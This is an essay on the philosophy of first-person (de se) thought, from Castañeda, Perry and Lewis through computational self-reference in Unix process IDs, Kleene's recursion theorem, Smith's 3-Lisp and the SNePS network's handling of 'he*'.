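# Self-files, self-pointers and computational implementations of first-person thought

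## The problem of first-person thought, 1966 to 1979

A first-person thought is one that its thinker would express with "I", such as "I am late" or "I left the gas on". A thought can be about its thinker without being first-person. Anna Berg may read in the newspaper that Anna Berg has won a prize and feel only mild envy, because she thinks the winner is someone else with the same name. She has a true belief about herself but has not yet thought "I have won". Philosophers have argued since the 1960s about what is missing in such cases, and about whether anyone could act without first-person thoughts. Over the same decades, programmers and logicians, mostly working on other problems, built systems with parts that refer to the system itself. Whether any such part does for a machine what "I" does for a thinker depends on what "I" does, and modern accounts of this began with a handful of papers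 between 1966 and 1979.

The words "I", "now" and "here" are indexicals, expressions whose reference depends on who uses them, when or where. Philosophers also apply the term to thoughts, though it doesn't fit them exactly. Torre and Weber point out in *What is Special about De Se Attitudes?* that the basketball player LeBron James might voice a first-person belief by saying "LeBron James does what is best for LeBron James", which contains no indexical. In *What is the Problem of De Se Attitudes?*, Ninan prefers to introduce first-person attitudes with examples, since most definitions of them already assume some disputed theory.

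### Castañeda's "he*"

Hector-Neri Castañeda's "'He': A Study in the Logic of Self-Consciousness" opened the modern discussion in 1966. He studied "I" indirectly, through sentences in which one person reports what another thinks. Suppose Privatus says, "The editor of *Soul* knows that he is a millionaire." On one reading, "he" refers to a third man. On the reading that interested Castañeda, the editor could express his knowledge by saying "I am a millionaire". Castañeda wrote the pronoun in this use as "he*" and called it a quasi-indicator.

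Speakers use ordinary indexicals to make their own references. When Privatus says "Anthony knows that I am a millionaire", he uses "I" to refer to himself. When he uses "he*", he makes no indexical reference of his own. The word stands inside the that-clause and takes its reference from a phrase outside it ("the editor of *Soul*"). Privatus uses it to attribute to the editor an indexical self-reference, which the editor would make with "I". *The Irreducibility of the Indexical 'I'* distinguishes "he*" from most indexicals by these two features, that the speaker makes no indexical reference with it and that he attributes one to somebody else.

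Castañeda used a story about a war hero to argue that no name or description means the same as "he*". A soldier performs heroic deeds in battle, is wounded, and loses his memory. *On Knowing Who I Am* (Perry, 2023) retells the story and calls him Elwood Fritchey. The soldier, who no longer knows his own name, later reads a biography of the hero and becomes an authority on him. "Fritchey knows that Fritchey was a hero" is now true, but "Fritchey knows that he* was a hero" is false. The first report stays true if any description from the biography replaces the second "Fritchey", so none of these descriptions means what "he*" means. Conversely, the soldier can know that he* has a headache without knowing that Fritchey has one. A description such as "the man now reading this page" would not avoid indexicals, since "now" and "this" are indexicals too.

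### The shopper, and three kinds of belief

Castañeda was concerned with the logic of reports. John Perry's *The Problem of the Essential Indexical* (1979) connected first-person thought with action. Perry once followed a trail of sugar round a supermarket, up one side of a tall counter and down the other, looking for the shopper with the torn sack to tell him he was making a mess. The trail got thicker with each lap. Perry finally realised that he was that shopper, stopped, and rearranged the sack in his own cart.

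The natural explanation of why Perry stopped is that he came to believe "I am making a mess." The explanation fails if a name replaces "I". A man who comes to believe that John Perry is making a mess has no reason to look into his own cart unless he also believes that he is John Perry, and that belief again contains the indexical. A description fails for the same reason. If he was thinking of himself as the only bearded philosopher in a Safeway store west of the Mississippi, he still needs the belief that he is that philosopher. He might also have shaved and gone to the A & P, in which case the belief about the bearded philosopher would be false while his belief that he was making a mess was true. Perry also describes a professor who knows all morning that the meeting starts at noon, but gets up only on coming to believe that it starts *now*.

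This is the source of what later writers call the essential-indexical thesis, the claim that action, or the explanation of action, requires indexical beliefs that no non-indexical belief can replace. Perry (2022) recalls in *Are There Essential Indexicals?* that Castañeda had already called "I" and "now" essential indexicals. The more careful claim made in 1979 is that replacing the indexical destroys the force of the explanation *or at least* requires further assumptions to preserve it. The cases directly support only the weaker claim that the explanation needs further assumptions without the indexical, not the stronger claim that the action itself requires an indexical belief.

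Perry then puts mirrors at the ends of the counter. The shopper sees his own reflection, with its torn sack, and takes it for a man in the next aisle. He points and says, truly, "He is making a mess." He now has a belief about John Perry in particular, but he walks faster instead of checking his own sack.

With the mirror added, the supermarket example illustrates all three kinds of belief that the literature distinguishes. A *de dicto* belief is belief in a complete proposition, and it need not involve any particular person the believer has in mind. The store manager has one if he thinks that the day's clumsiest shopper, whoever that is, will spill something. A *de re* belief is a belief about a particular individual, as when the shopper believes of the man he sees in the mirror that he is making a mess. A *de se* belief is a belief about oneself as oneself, which the shopper acquires when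 he is ready to say "I am making a mess". Oedipus also moves from *de re* to *de se* belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Consciousness* notes that he knows that the son of Laius and Jocasta was prophesied to kill Laius before he knows that he himself was.

### Lewis's two gods

The term *de se* comes from David Lewis's *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se* (1979), in which he asked what kind of thing one believes when one has a first-person belief. He had taken the objects of belief to be propositions, and propositions to be sets of possible worlds. On this view, to believe that a certain glue dissolves in acetone is to believe that one's own world is among those where it does, and learning more rules out more of the worlds that might be one's own.

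In a thought experiment, two gods know exactly which world they inhabit, so they know every proposition true at it. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Neither knows which of the two he is. If either found out, he would learn something even though he already knew every true proposition, so some knowledge is not knowledge of propositions.

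Lewis considers a reply on behalf of philosophers who believe that two worlds can be exactly alike except for which individual is which. Suppose there is a second world just like the gods' own, except that the two gods have traded places. Perhaps a god who cannot tell which mountain he is on merely cannot tell which of these worlds is his. Lewis grants that there is such a world and supposes the god knows he is not in it. The god still doesn't know which of the two mountains in his own world he lives on.

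Another complaint, which is harder to answer, is that Lewis's story assumes what it should prove. Anyone who thinks *de se* knowledge is knowledge of propositions will deny that beings who know every true proposition could fail to know who they are. Torre and Weber think this complaint is fair against Lewis's wording, and they restate the case using "objective knowledge", meaning information that anyone could have from any standpoint. It seems conceivable that a god could have all such knowledge and still not know where he is. A defender of the propositional view can reply that the notion of objective knowledge is itself biased against that view, but he now has to explain what is wrong with an intelligible story.

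Other sceptics think this is just an instance of Frege's puzzle. Someone can believe that Hesperus is bright without believing that Phosphorus is, although both names refer to Venus, and perhaps the shopper likewise has two ways of thinking of one man. Torre and Weber, in *De Se Puzzles and Frege Puzzles*, reply that objective information alone can resolve Frege's puzzle but not the *de se* one. The stargazer can learn from an astronomy book that Hesperus is Phosphorus, but the amnesiac has already read the relevant books and still does not know who he is. The reply is less obvious for the shopper, who would have stopped on hearing an announcement that John Perry was spilling sugar. But the announcement would have stopped him only because he believed that he was John Perry.

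### What the shopper came to believe

David Kaplan supplied a tool for the answers in *Demonstratives*, which circulated in mimeograph from 1977. He separated an expression's character from its content. The character is the rule that fixes the reference in each context of use; for "I" the rule is that it refers to whoever is speaking. The content is what the expression contributes, in a given context, to what the speaker says, and one can then ask whether that would be true in various circumstances. In symbols:

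character: contexts → contents

content: circumstances → truth values (for a whole sentence)

If two shoppers each say "I am making a mess", their sentences have the same character but different contents, because the first shopper's content is true in circumstances where the first shopper is making a mess, and the second's where the second is. If the second shopper points at the first and says "He is making a mess", she expresses the first shopper's content through a different character. Contexts must be distinguished from circumstances because the speaker in a context must be at the place of the context at its time, a restriction that can't plausibly be applied to circumstances in general. This is why nobody can say "I am here now" falsely, even though the speaker might have been somewhere else.

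Perry acknowledges that he reached his answer by applying Kaplan's distinction to Castañeda's problem. He first rejects two easier solutions. The first is to treat propositions as true or false only relative to a person and a time, so that "I am making a mess" is true for Perry at that time. But anyone can believe that it was true for Perry at that time, including a reader who isn't making a mess. The second is to suppose that each person has private propositions that nobody else can grasp. Perry has no decisive argument against such propositions, but he believes in one common world and sees nothing in the supermarket case that requires him to give up that belief.

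Perry proposes separating the state of believing from what the person believes by being in it. The state explains action, and sentences with indexicals classify it. Everyone ready to say "I am making a mess" is in the same state, and normal desires will lead each of them to look in a cart. What each believes depends on the state together with who is in it and when. Anyone, including the store manager, can believe that Perry is making a mess, and anyone can be in the state that goes with "I am making a mess". But only Perry believes that Perry is making a mess by being in that state.

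Lewis keeps a single object of belief but makes it a property instead of a proposition. To believe something is to ascribe a property to oneself. Believing that the glue dissolves in acetone, for example, is self-ascribing the property of inhabiting a world where it does. Every proposition has a matching property of this kind, so the account still covers ordinary belief. Other properties, like living on the tallest mountain, match no proposition, because some inhabitants of a world have them and others don't. Roderick Chisholm defended the same view, as Turner (2009) notes in *Fitting Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*. The view can also be stated in terms of centred worlds, each of which is a possible world together with a marked individual and time. Lewis takes this device from Quine, whose example is a cat that is fleeing a dog and wants to get on to a roof. In a world with two such cats, one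 on the roof and one in the dog's jaws, the cat wants the world centred on the first and fears the same world centred on the second.

Lewis needs an account of *de re* belief to handle the mirror case. A subject ascribes a property X to someone under a relation Z if he bears Z to that individual alone and self-ascribes the property of bearing Z to exactly one thing, which has X. This counts as *de re* belief when Z is a relation of acquaintance, roughly one that carries information reliably, such as watching or tracking. When Z is identity, the belief is *de se*. Lewis borrows an example from Kaplan that has the same structure as the shopper case. A man watches a figure in reflecting glass and sees that its trousers are on fire. He believes of himself, under the relation of watching, that his trousers are burning, but he does not yet self-ascribe burning trousers, though he soon will.

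| Shopper | State, by the sentence that classifies it (Perry) | What he believes (Perry) | Property he self-ascribes (Lewis) | Next action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perry at the mirror | "He is making a mess" | Of Perry, that he is making a mess | Watching someone who is making a mess | Walks faster |
| Perry after the discovery | "I am making a mess" | Of Perry, that he is making a mess | Making a mess | Looks in his cart |
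| Another man with a torn sack, after his own discovery | "I am making a mess" | Of that other man, that he is making a mess | Making a mess | Looks in his cart |

The action varies with the state and with the self-ascribed property. It does not vary with what, in Perry's sense, the shopper believes.

Lewis's answer resembles the relative propositions that Perry rejected, but it narrowly avoids Perry's objection. Perry argued that one must still believe the proposition true *for* somebody, and that picking out the right person brings the indexical back. On Lewis's account, a subject doesn't have to pick anyone out, because he can self-ascribe a property only on his own behalf. This moves the first-personal element from the object of belief to the relation of believing.

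Lewis concedes that Perry's scheme works as well as his and objects only that it is more complicated. The added complexity does make some cases of agreement easier to describe. In an example of Perry's, a madman named Heimson believes that he is David Hume. Heimson and Hume both self-ascribe the property of being Hume, so on Lewis's account they believe alike, although Hume is right and Heimson is wrong. If Heimson convinces his psychiatrist, the two agree about who Heimson is, but the psychiatrist does not self-ascribe being Hume. Perry can say that they share a belief about Heimson, whereas Lewis has to reconstruct the agreement from each man's self-ascriptions and his relation to Heimson. Ninan takes the real lesson of *de se* attitudes to be that no single object can explain both what people do and when they agree.

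Lewis argues that worlds are too coarse even for explaining action. Lingens, an amnesiac whom he also takes from Perry, is lost in a library. He knows that he is one of two lost amnesiacs, one at Stanford, where the way out is down, and the other in the Widener library at Harvard, where the way out is up. In a world where both go down, the outcome is good if he is the man at Stanford and bad if he is the man in Widener. A theory of his choice has to give these two outcomes different values, even though they belong to the same world. Lewis therefore assigns probabilities and utilities to centred worlds and leaves the rest of decision theory unchanged.

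### Three questions

Both theories classify the shoppers correctly, but neither explains how a mental state leads a shopper to act. Perry writes that a good philosophy of mind should explain this in detail, but that his aim is only to clarify what needs explaining. Lewis takes self-ascription as given. To determine whether a machine could have first-person thoughts, we have to go further and separate three questions that are easy to confuse in the supermarket example.

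One question about first-person thought is what makes a representation refer to the system that has it. Kaplan's rule is an answer for the spoken word "I". A second question is what makes a representation function as a thought about oneself, so that the system collects what it learns about itself there and uses it to guide what it does about itself. A third is whether action requires such a thought. In *The Myth of the Essential Indexical* (1990), Ruth Millikan gave a reason for keeping reference and guidance separate: to act, an agent does not generally need to take into account the relation between an indexical and its referent. Her point allows for a symbol that always refers to its owner but does not guide the owner's actions.

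Such symbols are common in computing. An operating system gives every running program, or process, a number, and a process can make a call that returns its own number. The call is a self-pointer, a program element that resolves to whatever system is executing it, and this rule fully explains its reference. If two processes run the same program, the call may return 4127 in one and 4128 in the other, and both results are correct, much as "I" refers to whoever says it.

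Suppose the program prints this number at the top of its log and never uses it again. A message arrives that process 4127 is filling the disk. Process 4127 stores the message, as it would store one about any other process, and goes on writing, like the shopper who sees himself in the mirror without recognizing himself. If we add a line that compares the number in the message with the number from the call and stops the writing when they match, the number guides what the process does about itself, whether or not this counts as thought. The call still refers exactly as it did before. If we then remove the call and the comparison, and have the program stop writing whenever the disk reports that it is nearly full, the writing still stops, but without any representation of the process. Critics and defenders of the essential-indexical thesis would later dispute whether a person could similarly straighten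 a torn sack without representing himself. Facts about how "I" or a process number gets its reference will not settle that dispute.

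## Programs that refer to themselves, up to 1986

The simplest way to give a program a term for itself is to store one. When process 4121 starts, it can put the numeral 4121 into a variable, `me`, and read the variable whenever it needs its own number. This requires only memory. The process can instead call the operating system each time, which requires the system to track which process is running. Both methods give the same answer as long as nothing copies process 4121.

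### The copied process

In Unix, the operating system that Bell Laboratories developed from 1969, a process can duplicate itself by calling `fork`. The copy has the same program and memory contents, and both processes continue from the same instruction. Suppose process 4121 stores its process number in a variable `me` and then calls `fork`, which creates process 4122. The variable `me` now holds 4121 in both processes, which is wrong in the copy. The call `getpid` returns 4121 in the original and 4122 in the copy.

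The system call `getpid` takes no argument and returns the ID number of the process that calls it. The operating system keeps a record for each process and a pointer to the record of the running process. It updates the pointer whenever it switches to another process. `getpid` follows the pointer and reads the ID from the record, so a process needs no information about itself to get its own ID.

This is why only the call to `getpid` behaves like "I". It has something like a character in Kaplan's sense, whereas the number stored in `me` behaves like a name and refers to process 4121 whichever process uses it. A copy that uses the number for itself resembles Heimson, who applies Hume's name to himself. If the program ends with an instruction to stop process `me`, and the copy reaches that instruction first, the copy stops the original and keeps running. If the original has already ended, the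 system may have given the number 4121 to an unrelated process, in which case the copy stops that process. With `getpid` in place of `me`, each process stops itself.

The number `getpid` returns is again only a name. If process 4122 stores it and then forks, the new copy inherits a number that is wrong for it. For some years the GNU C library, through which most Linux programs make their system calls, saved the result of `getpid` to avoid repeating the call. This replaced a self-pointer with a stored name, so a process whose parent had bypassed the library to create it could receive its parent's number.

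Object-oriented languages have a self-pointer too, called `this` in Simula 67 and `self` in Smalltalk. An object combines data with the procedures that work on them. For example, a bank's program might have an object for each account, with all the accounts sharing one `withdraw` procedure. When the program runs `withdraw` for account 17, the system typically passes the address of account 17 as a hidden argument, and `this` stands for that address. If `getpid` is called during the same withdrawal, it returns the number of the whole process, which may contain thousands of accounts. Two self-pointers in one line of code can therefore refer to different things, and there is no more reason to call one of those things the program's "self" than the other.

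### Kleene's recursion theorem

A process can also obtain the text of the program it runs, by making a copy outside itself. If the program had to contain the complete copy, that copy would have to contain another, and so on. *Machine Self-Reference*, a research page on the theory of such programs, illustrates the solution with a picture of a robot that has a transparent front and faces a mirror and a board. The robot sees its whole mechanism in the mirror, corrects for the reversal, and copies its program onto the board.

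The logician Stephen Kleene had proved in 1938 that a program can manage without the mirror. Write φₚ(y) for the output of program p on input y. Kleene's recursion theorem states that for every computable function g of two arguments there is a program e such that

φₑ(y) = g(e, y) for every input y.

Here g is any computable function of a program's text p and an input y, and e is a program that computes g(p, y) with its own text as p. If g(p, y) is y plus the length of p, then e adds the length of its own text to its input. If g(p, y) is p, then e prints its own text.

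The proof needs a routine s that takes a two-input program p and a text x and returns a one-input program, which is p with x already filled in as its first input. Such a routine is easy to write. Let d be the two-input program that computes g(s(x, x), y) from x and y, and let e be s(d, d). Running e on y means running d on the inputs d and y. The result is g(s(d, d), y), which is g(e, y) because s(d, d) is e.

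The same trick works in English. Consider the instruction:

> Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who carries it out prints the instruction itself. The words outside the quotation marks correspond to d as a program and the words inside to d as an input. In Python, a later language, a self-printing program takes two lines:

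```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
print(s % s)
```

The first line stores a template of the program with a gap in it (`%r`), and the second fills the gap with the template itself, in quotation marks, and prints the result.

But the theorem is about texts, and processes 4121 and 4122 run the same text. Each can obtain all of it by Kleene's method, but the text doesn't show which process is reading it. *Machine Self-Reference* describes the robot as having complete low-level self-knowledge, but this knowledge covers only its design. If we replaced the mirror with a second robot of the same make and switched off the correction for reversal, the first robot would write the same program on the board. Like either of Lewis's gods, it would still lack information about which of the two it was.

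Having its own text doesn't determine what a program does with it. According to the page, the robot uses its self-knowledge however its builder chose, and the builder could have chosen anything an algorithm can do. The page also reports a result from Jim Royer's dissertation about the control structures of programming languages. Neither self-reference nor if-then-else can be built from the other alone, but together they are enough to build any control structure. The result isn't about thought, but it fits the example of the process that was filling the disk, which needed a conditional as well as its own number.

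### 3-Lisp

A program's text usually stays the same while the program runs, so to find out what has gone wrong halfway through a calculation, the program needs a description of its state at that moment. Brian Cantwell Smith began to work on such descriptions in the 1970s at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto. According to Henry Thompson's foreword to Smith's *Computational Reflections*, Smith tried, as an exercise, to describe the data structures of a knowledge representation language, KRL, in KRL itself. These descriptions were only commentary, but in the next version of the language he wanted them to affect how the system ran. He called the idea reflection.

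3-Lisp, which he presented in his 1982 dissertation and in *Reflection and Semantics in Lisp* (1984), applies the idea to a whole programming language. An interpreter runs a Lisp program by reading its expressions and carrying them out. Lisp programs have the same form as Lisp data, so programmers had long written Lisp interpreters in Lisp. Such an interpreter produces the same results as the underlying interpreter that runs it, but more slowly. However, it is a model of the underlying interpreter and has no access to that interpreter's state. It cannot look up a variable whose value only the underlying interpreter holds, and a program that executes an instruction to quit inside the model does not make the model quit.

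The state of a Lisp interpreter in the middle of a calculation has two parts. The environment records what each variable currently stands for. The continuation is what remains to be done with the result of the current expression. Suppose the program is evaluating `(+ 1 (f x))` and has reached `(f x)`. The environment gives the values of `f` and `x`, and the continuation is to add 1 to the result and proceed from there. An ordinary Lisp program can use its variables and return results, but it cannot examine the environment or the continuation itself.

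In 3-Lisp it can do so by calling a reflective procedure. If `f` is one, the body of `f` runs one level above the program that called it, as if it were part of the interpreter's own code. It receives as arguments the expressions that followed `f` in the call, the environment and the continuation. The body of `f` can then look up `x`. It can pass 5 to the continuation, so that the program below resumes and the addition gives 6. It can have the interpreter evaluate some other expression in an environment where `x` has a new value. It can also discard the continuation, in which case the addition never happens. Smith uses this mechanism to write, as ordinary user code, constructs that other dialects have to build in, such as `CATCH`, which marks a point to which a program can jump back when it abandons a calculation.

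The body of `f` is also a 3-Lisp program, so an interpreter has to run it, and it may call reflective procedures too. Smith therefore defines 3-Lisp as an infinite tower of interpreters, each running the one below. He constructs the tower as a limit, starting with a Lisp whose programs run on an interpreter written in Lisp. Another copy of the interpreter then runs that one, and so on, and a change to the interpreter connects the levels. A finite machine can implement the tower because all the levels above some point together hold only a finite amount of information, so the machine can create each level only when a program moves up into it.

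One can describe the result as a single processor that moves up and down the tower or as infinitely many processors that run at once. Smith declines to choose, since the two descriptions are equivalent in behaviour. He also remarks that the interpreters on which he modelled 3-Lisp can refer to structures but cannot refer to a process, because nobody has a theory of what a process is. 3-Lisp programs can thus examine their own state in great detail without having a term for the agent whose state it is.

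Reflective procedures in 3-Lisp examine the state of the process that runs them. If process 4121 forked while running 3-Lisp, a reflective procedure would receive the original's environment in the original and the copy's environment in the copy, much as `getpid` returns a different number in each. But the copy's environment would still record that `me` is 4121. The procedure would receive an accurate description of the copy's state, but that state would include the wrong process number.

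### Causal connection

Smith thought that to reason about itself, a system needs an account of itself, a connection between the account and the system, and a vantage point far enough away to have itself in view but close enough to make out the details. Without the connection, he writes, the account is as useless as a drunk's lecture on the evils of drink when the drunk doesn't realize that it applies to him. Perry's shopper makes the same error at the mirror. In Smith's other example, a canoeist capsizes in rapids and swims ashore to work out what he did wrong. He needs a description of what he was doing when the canoe went over. A name for himself or a general description of himself would not help. Once he has found his mistake, the revised account must also change how he paddles.

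The causal connection between the system and the description must therefore run in both directions. An ordinary debugger, a tool for inspecting a program in mid-run, connects them both ways. It displays the machine's records of unfinished procedure calls, which are always available and accurate because the machine uses them to run the program. If the programmer changes a value in the display, the debugger changes the underlying record, and the program continues with the new value. The text on the robot's board has no connection back to the robot, so rewriting a line of it would not change what the robot does.

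Many earlier studies of self-reference did not include this requirement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes an agent's reference to herself from the self-reference of sentences that lead to paradoxes, and logicians worked mainly on the latter. Some of their work did concern belief. Perlis (1985) argued in *Languages with self-reference I* that a proper treatment of beliefs and concepts needs a language that can express facts about its own syntax and semantics, and he gave a theory of quotation for this purpose. Nothing in such a language by itself causes a statement about an expression to change that expression because, as Smith points out, mathematical systems don't run.

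The canoe example shows that someone needs a two-way connection to correct his own behaviour, but not that a description needs one to be about its owner. The canoeist's passport refers to him, although changing what it says would not change how he paddles. Smith's semantics allows for this because it gives every structure inside a computer two kinds of significance, what it designates in the world and what the interpreter does with it. The numeral 3 designates the number three, whatever the interpreter does with the numeral. He argues that if a symbol had no meaning apart from how the interpreter treats it, we could describe that treatment but not call it correct or incorrect. He thought existing Lisps treated symbols incorrectly, because when they evaluate an expression, they sometimes return the thing it designates and sometimes a simpler expression for the same thing. As a result, adding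 1 to a quotation of the numeral 2 gives 3.

In *Computational Reflections*, Smith separates reference from causation more sharply. A simulation of traffic in Bangalore would still be about Bangalore even if it ran inside a lead vault, where nothing in Bangalore could affect it. By contrast, much of what a reflective system's symbols refer to is inside the system, where a designer can make a description and the thing it describes affect each other. On this view, the causal connection in 3-Lisp adds something to a reference that already exists, so it explains how a representation functions as a thought about oneself, not what makes it refer.

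### Why a system would need to refer to itself

3-Lisp shows how a system can describe itself and act on the description. In *Varieties of Self-Reference* (1986), Smith gives a general reason to want such a system. A representation's meaning depends partly on circumstances it does not mention, including the other representations and processes in the same system and the system's place in the world. This dependence makes it easy for the system to act but limits what it can express, generalize and communicate.

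Suppose a computer has a sensor that turns on a signal, DISK FULL, and a program that stops writing when the signal comes on. The signal doesn't identify which disk is full or when. That information is unnecessary because the sensor and the program are both on this computer and the program responds at once. But if the computer passes the signal to another computer on the network, the second computer stops writing to its own half-empty disk. If the first computer saves the signal for a week, the signal may be false by the time a program reads it. The signal also can't represent the fact that two disks are full, or that disks in this building fill faster than those next door.

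Perry's professor illustrates the same trade-off. He gets out of his chair when he thinks "The meeting starts now", but that sentence would be useless on an invitation, which should give the time as "noon".

To fix this, the computer needs a name, say "ada", and a program that converts between the two forms. Before sending a message, the program turns DISK FULL into "ada's disk was full at 14:05". When it receives a message that ada's disk is full, it turns on the DISK FULL signal. On Smith's account, causally connected self-reference does this in general. It makes implicit information explicit so that the system can generalize and communicate, then makes it implicit again so that the system can act. Without the causal connection, the system would either be confined to its own situation or have general information that it could not act on.

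He distinguishes three such mechanisms, each with its own notion of self. The table applies them to the computer with the full disk.

| Mechanism | Notion of self | What it would add to the computer |
|---|---|---|
| Autonymy | A unity | A name, "ada", that connects messages about ada to its own signal |
| Introspection | A complex system | An account of which of its programs turn the signal on and which respond to it |
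| Reflection | An independent agent in the world | An account of itself as one of several computers whose writing fills a shared disk |

In 1984, Smith described 3-Lisp as a limited and rather introspective form of reflection. A 3-Lisp program can examine the environment and continuation of its own computation, but the language gives it no account of its position relative to other things.

These mechanisms only partly overcome the dependence. The name "ada" works only where no other computer has that name, and an office across town may have one. Process numbers have the same limit, since every computer in the building may be running a process 4121. Adding the building's name would distinguish the two computers called "ada", but only if no other building had that name. A system can state any one of the circumstances it relies on, but not all of them at once.

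### What a self-pointer has besides its reference

`getpid` provides half of the causal connection that Smith requires, and only for one fact. The number it returns depends on which process makes the call, but gives no other information about the process's state, and it doesn't affect what the process does unless the program uses it. Autonymy in Smith's sense is a causally connected mechanism, so the process that only printed its number in a log doesn't have even autonymy.

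People also have idle first-person thoughts. Someone can think "I was born on a Tuesday" and never act on it, and the thought is still clearly first-personal. But if he hears that the museum is free this week for anyone born on a Tuesday, he will expect to get in without paying. His thought was idle only because he had not yet had a reason to use it. The number in the log would stay idle whatever information the process received about process 4121, because no part of the program connects the two.

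The pointer `this` has a larger role, because `withdraw` uses it to find the balance each time it changes the balance of account 17. The pointer thus guides what the account does to itself, but it isn't enough to identify messages about the account. If a message arrives that account 17 is frozen, `withdraw` goes on paying out unless the program compares the 17 in the message with the number stored in the object that `this` picks out. In Simula a programmer can usually omit the pointer and write just `balance`, which the compiler interprets as the balance of the current object. Similarly, a process can end itself with the call `exit`, which takes no process number. The call affects the right process because that process makes it. The disk signal was easy to act on because it depended on circumstances in the same way.

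Adding a comparison with the result of `getpid`, as in the disk-filling process, supplies the missing connection. The comparison still works after a fork, so the original responds to news about 4121 and the copy to news about 4122. But the program responds only to the kinds of news for which someone has written a response. A process that stops writing when it learns that it is filling the disk may do nothing when it learns that it is using too much memory, whereas the shopper, once he thinks "I am making a mess", can apologize, pay for the sugar or hide behind the counter. Some later robot architectures used a single self term to collect everything the robot learned about itself and make it available to whatever the robot did next.

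## Reporting another's first-person belief in SNePS, 1984 to 1997

A program that converses about people has to handle their first-person thoughts. When a user types "John believes that he is rich", the program must store a belief that John would express with "I", without confusing John with itself or with another John. William Rapaport and Stuart Shapiro worked on this problem in Buffalo in the 1980s, using a program called SNePS (Semantic Network Processing System). They gave the program a way to represent Castañeda's quasi-indicator "he*", but had to change that representation within two years.

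### Cassie's network

A semantic network consists of nodes connected by labelled arrows, or arcs. In SNePS the nodes stand for concepts, and each proposition has its own node. To store "John is rich", the program creates one node, say B2, for a person, a second for the proposition that this person has the name "John", and a third for the proposition that this person is rich. The third node has an arc labelled OBJECT to B2 and an arc labelled PROPERTY to the node for richness, which has an arc to the word "rich". The system marks the propositions it accepts and draws conclusions only from those.

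Shapiro and Rapaport (1986), in *SNePS Considered as a Fully Intensional Propositional Semantic Network*, interpret the whole network as the mind of one agent. The Buffalo group calls this agent Cassie and the marked propositions her beliefs, which leaves open whether she believes things as people do. Every node stands for something as Cassie thinks of it. If she hears of the Morning Star and later of the Evening Star without knowing they are the same planet, she has two nodes. When she finds out, she keeps both and adds a proposition that links them. Rapaport, Wiebe and Dipert (1988), in *Intensional Knowledge Representation*, also require that no concept have more than one node.

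When Cassie learns that John believes that Lucy is rich, she builds a node for this report with arcs to John as the agent, to believing as the act, and to the proposition that Lucy is rich as the object. She marks the report as something she believes, but not the proposition about Lucy, since she may think John is wrong. John's belief space in her network consists of everything she takes him to have thought of. She can build further spaces inside it, such as one for what John thinks Mary believes. Cassie has no direct access to John's mind, so she has to represent his thoughts with her own concepts.

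Cassie may already know a Lucy, who is young, when the user tells her that John believes that Lucy is rich. In *Quasi-Indexical Reference in Propositional Semantic Networks* (1984), Rapaport and Shapiro proposed that she use a new node for John's Lucy until she learns that the two are the same. The proposition that this person has the name "Lucy" then belongs to John's belief space, because the name is part of how John thinks of her. If the user says instead that John believes *of* Cassie's Lucy that she is rich, Cassie uses her existing node, and the name stays outside John's belief space.

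In *Logical Foundations for Belief Representation*, Rapaport (1986) calls the first kind of report *de dicto* and the second *de re*. He applies the terms to reports because he doubts that there are two corresponding kinds of believing.

### Two reports about John

In an example from Rapaport and Shapiro, the magazine *Byte* has just appointed John as its editor, but he hasn't heard yet. He believes that the editor of *Byte* is rich, because he knows that the job pays well. He also believes that he* is not rich, because he has lost a lot of money on the stock market. If Cassie, who knows about the appointment, had a single node for John, for the editor and for the person John calls "I", she would take John to believe that the same person is rich and not rich, although John has made no error of logic.

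A network in Maida and Shapiro (1982) for a similar sentence had used one node in this way. For "John believes that he* is rich", such a network has a node B2 with the name "John", and B2 believes that B2 is rich. Rapaport and Shapiro objected that the program would build the same network for "John believes that John is rich". If a user told Cassie the first sentence and asked her about the second, she would find the answer already stored and say yes without applying any rule of inference. But if John has forgotten his name, the first sentence can be true and the second false.

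They therefore gave each sentence its own network:

| Part of the network | "John believes that John is rich" | "John believes that he* is rich" |
|---|---|---|
| The believer | B2, who Cassie believes has the name "John" | B2, who Cassie believes has the name "John" |
| The person the belief is about | B4, someone John thinks of by name | B3, John as he thinks of himself |
| How John thinks of that person | B2 believes that B4 has the name "John" | B2 believes "B3 is me" |
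| What John believes about that person | B2 believes that B4 is rich | B2 believes that B3 is rich |

"B3 is me" is a proposition node with a single arc, labelled EGO, to B3. Because John believes this proposition, B3 is his concept of himself. The *de se* and *de dicto* networks otherwise have the same form, so a *de se* report is a *de dicto* report with "me" in place of a name.

Now suppose John reads his letter of appointment and comes to believe that he* is the editor. Rapaport and Shapiro gave Cassie a rule for such cases:

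x believes F(y), and x believes z = y → x believes F(z)

With John as x, the editor as y and B3 as z, Cassie concludes that John believes that he* is rich. The rule did not apply before John read the letter, when only Cassie believed that he was the editor. The rule still idealizes John because, as James Moor pointed out to Rapaport, someone can hold both beliefs and fail to combine them.

Rapaport surveyed other programs that reasoned about beliefs and found that hardly any took account of "he*". In Philip Cohen and Raymond Perrault's planning system, for example, an agent AGT moves from one place to another only if AGT believes that AGT wants to move. If AGT is a name, an agent who doesn't know its own name can't meet this condition. Yorick Wilks and Janusz Bien's program worked out how John sees himself by copying its own beliefs about John. On Rapaport's reading, if the program believes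 that John is the editor and is rich, it copies both beliefs into John's view of himself, where they contradict his belief that he* is not rich.

### What John knows

People can only know what is true, so if a reliable source tells Cassie that John knows that Lucy is rich, she should conclude that Lucy is rich. The general rule is "A knows that P, so P". Castañeda noticed in 1966 that the rule seems to fail when P contains "he*". From "John knows that he* is rich" we can't conclude "he* is rich", because "he*" takes its reference from "John", which is missing from the conclusion.

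The 1984 network avoids the stranded pronoun but leads to a false conclusion. Rapaport, Shapiro and Wiebe (1997), in *Quasi-Indexicals and Knowledge Reports*, demonstrated this by typing in the rule, then "You are poor", then "John knows that he is rich". Cassie applied the rule twice:

Know(B2, Ego(B3)) → Ego(B3)

Know(B2, Rich(B3)) → Rich(B3)

She then announced that she was rich.

The first inference is the mistake. Ego(B3) is the proposition "B3 is me", and when John believes it, "me" refers to John. The rule marks that node as one of Cassie's own beliefs, where "me" refers to Cassie. She therefore takes John's concept of himself for her concept of herself and expresses B3 as "I". The second inference is harmless, since B3 is John as he thinks of himself, and John is rich.

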